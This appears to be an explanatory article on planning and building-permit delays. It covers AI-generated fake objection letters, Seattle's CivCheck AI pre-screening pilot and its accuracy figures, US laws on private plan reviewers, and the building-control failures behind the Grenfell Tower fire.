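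Quartermain also sees a benefit, since AI can help residents who would otherwise find the system too hard to understand. A resident may know that a road floods every winter but not which policy makes that relevant. But councils have difficulty finding that resident's comment among hundreds of generic ones.

Councils are supposed to weigh the planning reasons in objections rather than count the letters, so many weak objections should cause more delay than error. Invented objectors are harder to deal with, because they can mislead a council about what the neighbours have experienced. Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* describes a property company's chief executive who pleaded guilty after using AI to write objections to a London nightclub from neighbours who did not exist. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay £85 in costs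 plus a small surcharge.

The Planning Advisory Service has responded with instructions for chatbots, asking them to write no more than 1,000 words on a typical application, not to invent case law and not to send automated mass submissions. This may help an honest resident whose chatbot follows the instructions, but someone running a mass campaign can ignore them. The Planning Inspectorate, which hears appeals, expects people to declare significant AI use in their evidence, as set out in its guidance *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*. Checking that objectors are real people would do more to prevent fraud than asking whether they used AI.

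If a council doesn't decide an application in time, normally within eight weeks, or 13 for a major project, the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate unless they have agreed to a longer limit. A council that spends weeks on objections can therefore pass its backlog to the Inspectorate, while the applicant still has no permission to build.

### How long applicants wait

On 5 November 2026, the San Francisco Department of Building Inspection was assigning reviewers to building plans that had arrived before 28 August, according to its *In-house permits*. The plans had waited about ten weeks, and applicants could expect the review to begin a week later. These figures cover only one day, so they don't show whether the queue was growing.

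In Seattle, the time to issue a permit roughly tripled over a decade, city official Leah Tivoli told GeekWire. She blamed unclear requirements, complex codes and the difficulty of dealing with several departments. Better instructions can help with some of this. The City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle’s Permitting Process* reports that 50 to 70 percent of applications arrived incomplete or incorrect. After the drainage team improved its guides and made help videos, the share of applications that passed their first drainage review rose from 1 percent to more than 20 percent.

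England's official planning figures can hide delays because they count decisions made within agreed extensions as on time. In early 2026, councils decided 91 percent of major applications within 13 weeks or an extension agreed with the applicant. Without the extensions, the figure was 19 percent. More staff may help. The housing ministry's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* found that the average planning department had grown, but recruitment problems were still widespread and departments lacked some specialist skills.

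### Seattle's test of CivCheck

The most detailed public evaluation of an AI permit tool is the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. CivCheck uses AI to convert forms and drawings into structured data, then applies fixed rules to the data. It is meant to help applicants correct their plans before submitting them.

The CivCheck pilot ran from March to October 2025. The company's employees, rather than applicants, loaded real applications into the software, and city staff compared its findings with their own. The tests covered small residential buildings, which follow a simpler code than large ones.

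The completeness test used 29 applications that staff had already screened. CivCheck ran 34 checks for missing documents, signatures, scales and similar problems. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending applications back, but 35 of them involved matters the software had not been set up to check. CivCheck found 48 of the other 55, which is 87 percent of those and just over half of all 90. It also flagged as missing four topographic surveys that staff had decided were unnecessary, including the one for the basement project.

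The compliance test covered 57 applications that were still under review. CivCheck made 1,262 checks against a set of 67 rules on subjects such as building height, smoke alarms, handrails and escape windows. City reviewers completed their normal reviews before looking at the results, to guard against the software influencing them.

CivCheck's results matched the reviewers' final decisions on 91.7 percent of the checks. It passed something reviewers wanted corrected in 6.4 percent (about 81 checks) and flagged something they accepted in 1.9 percent (about 24).

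The 91.7 percent agreement with reviewers is less impressive than it sounds, because most parts of a plan comply. If one check in ten required a correction, a program that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers 90 percent of the time, and CivCheck missed 64 percent of the 126 problems. If one in five did, that program would have agreed 80 percent of the time, and CivCheck missed about a third of the problems. The city's report doesn't give the number of problems, so the share CivCheck catches can't be calculated.

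The city also treated reviewers' silence as agreement. Reviewers commented on only 86 checks, but the comparison with their final decisions implies about 105 disagreements, so at least 19 disagreements drew no comment. The company also adjusted its rules during the test to match the reviewers' interpretations. This is a normal way to improve such a tool, but testing it on new applications would give a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

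The city then estimated how much time applicants would save in two scenarios if they fixed every error that CivCheck found. The narrower scenario used the pilot's completeness checks and assumed that the compliance checks would prevent one zoning review and one structural review. The broader scenario assumed that software could do every completeness check and save a round of plan review.

| | Actual | Narrower scenario | Broader scenario |
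|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to pass completeness screening | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Average rounds of completeness screening | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days to pass plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Median rounds of plan review | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The city's headline figure of 46 days saved at the screening stage comes from the broader scenario. The checks the city tested would save about 25 days, which is still a large gain if applicants fix the errors.

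Plan review is harder to speed up because about six teams work in parallel, and a round ends only when the slowest team finishes. If five teams need three weeks each and the drainage team needs five weeks, the round would take five weeks even if software halved the other teams' work.

The 14 staff members surveyed mostly liked the tool, and 71 percent said the pilot had improved their view of AI. Structural reviewers were more sceptical that it could assess complex engineering. Some of the 20 builders, architects and other outsiders interviewed worried that a poor pre-screening tool would become another hurdle.

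In June 2026, Seattle recommended a further pilot with real applicants, limited to completeness checks (City of Seattle, 2026). Participation would be voluntary, and city staff would still review every plan. The city had included money for the pilot in its 2026 budget, but said it was still exploring funding and other support for such tools.

That cautious plan fits the evidence. If CivCheck misses a problem during pre-screening, a human reviewer can still catch it. If the city later replaced that reviewer with the same software, it would miss the same errors again, as when authors and reviewers use the same model. Applicants could also keep changing a drawing until it passed, which would favour drawings that the software misreads.

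### Results elsewhere

*How Seattle is Using AI to Address the Root Cause*, published by Clariti, which bought CivCheck, advertises a projected saving of 81 days per permit at the screening stage. Seattle's own estimate is 46 days, and the median application spent 54.5 days in screening. Clariti might have used an average that included some extremely slow applications, but that figure is a poor guide to what most applicants would save.

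Denver has also launched CivCheck. PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits* reports that before the launch, the city had already cut the time it spends on permits for houses and duplexes by about 45 percent since 2023. Comparing waiting times before and after the launch could therefore overstate the software's effect. Denver's planning department cut 59 budgeted positions for 2026, leaving 251. If the software saves less time than expected, the department will have fewer people to do the remaining work. The city offers to refund up to $10,000 in fees if it misses a deadline, which compensates applicants but gives a short-staffed office a reason to hurry.

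In England, Milton Keynes council says AI has cut about eight days from processing by helping to check that applications are complete, according to City AM's *Councils turn to AI to boost housebuilding*. There is no published comparison group for that figure. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes a government prototype intended to cut the time for decisions on home extensions and similar work from eight weeks to four. Officers would still make the final decision.

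### Deadlines and private reviewers

Some American states let applicants have their plans checked elsewhere when a building department is slow. Until 2036, the California Legislature's *CA AB253* lets an applicant for certain new housing hire a private professional to check the plans if the city expects to take more than 30 business days or misses a 30-day deadline. The law took effect when the governor signed it on 10 October 2025, according to Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *New 2026 Laws Impacting Building Permits for New Housing* (2026).

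California's *AB 253* requires the private reviewer to sign an affidavit under penalty of perjury. The city then has ten business days to consider the report and either issue the permit or explain why the plans don't comply. The city keeps the final decision, but it has little time to find a mistake that the private reviewer missed. The threat of perjury should deter deliberate lies, but it does little to stop an honest reviewer from reading too quickly.

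In Texas, too, applicants must wait for the authority to miss a deadline before they can use an outside reviewer. The Texas Local Government Code's *Third-Party Review or Inspection Required* allows this if the authority has not acted by the 15th day after a decision was due. With a 45-day deadline, that would be after about 60 days. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 14*, which created the rule in 2023, bars applicants and designers from reviewing their own work. A 2025 bill would have removed the wait, but the 2026 text of the law still includes it.

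In 2025, Florida law let owners hire a private reviewer from the start. If the building official failed to object in time, usually within 20 business days, the law treated the application as approved. An overloaded department could therefore lose its chance to refuse a permit, although a private professional would have reviewed the plans.

These laws add reviewing capacity when a department can't hire quickly, and every applicant who leaves the public queue shortens it for the others. But private firms may recruit the same experienced reviewers that cities need. The laws also let applicants choose and pay their own reviewer, so a reviewer who rejects too many plans may lose customers.

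### What went wrong at Grenfell Tower

The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The flames spread up the outside through combustible cladding that contractors had added during a refurbishment. The local council's building control department had issued a completion certificate for the work in July 2016.

The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, found that the department had not properly scrutinised the design or the choice of materials. It said the council bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition after the refurbishment. The project's fire engineers had predicted in a draft report that the changes would not make the outside of the building more likely to spread fire. They said they would confirm this in a later version, but never produced one. The people who chose the materials each thought someone else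 was responsible for making sure the materials were safe.

Workload played some part, since the council's surveyor told the inquiry that he had handled up to 130 projects at a time. But the inquiry also found a deeper problem, which was that the system created conflicts of interest. Developers in England could choose between the council and private inspectors, so both competed for work. Private inspectors' commercial interest in keeping customers conflicted with their duty to protect the public, and competition created a similar conflict for councils. The National House Building Council, a large private provider of building control, had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings.

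All of this could have happened without a surge in applications. A department with plenty of time could still have treated developers as clients to help through the process, and reading the drawings faster with software would not have changed that. Software might have flagged the cladding, but someone would still have had to be willing to stop the work.

The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should perform building control. In 2023, England had already stopped developers of tall residential buildings from choosing their own inspector and made a national regulator responsible for building control on those projects. Work on a new tower can't start until the regulator approves the design. The 2023 change ended competition between inspectors for these developers' business, but many applicants in 2025 waited far longer than the regulator's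 12-week target.

American states could add private reviewers without letting applicants choose them. Before AB 253, California required cities that took more than 30 days to review plans to hire or contract with a private plan checker, so the city was the reviewer's client. A city could return to that arrangement, charge applicants for the cost and assign reviewers at random. It could also have its own staff recheck a sample of the approved plans and stop using reviewers who missed serious problems.
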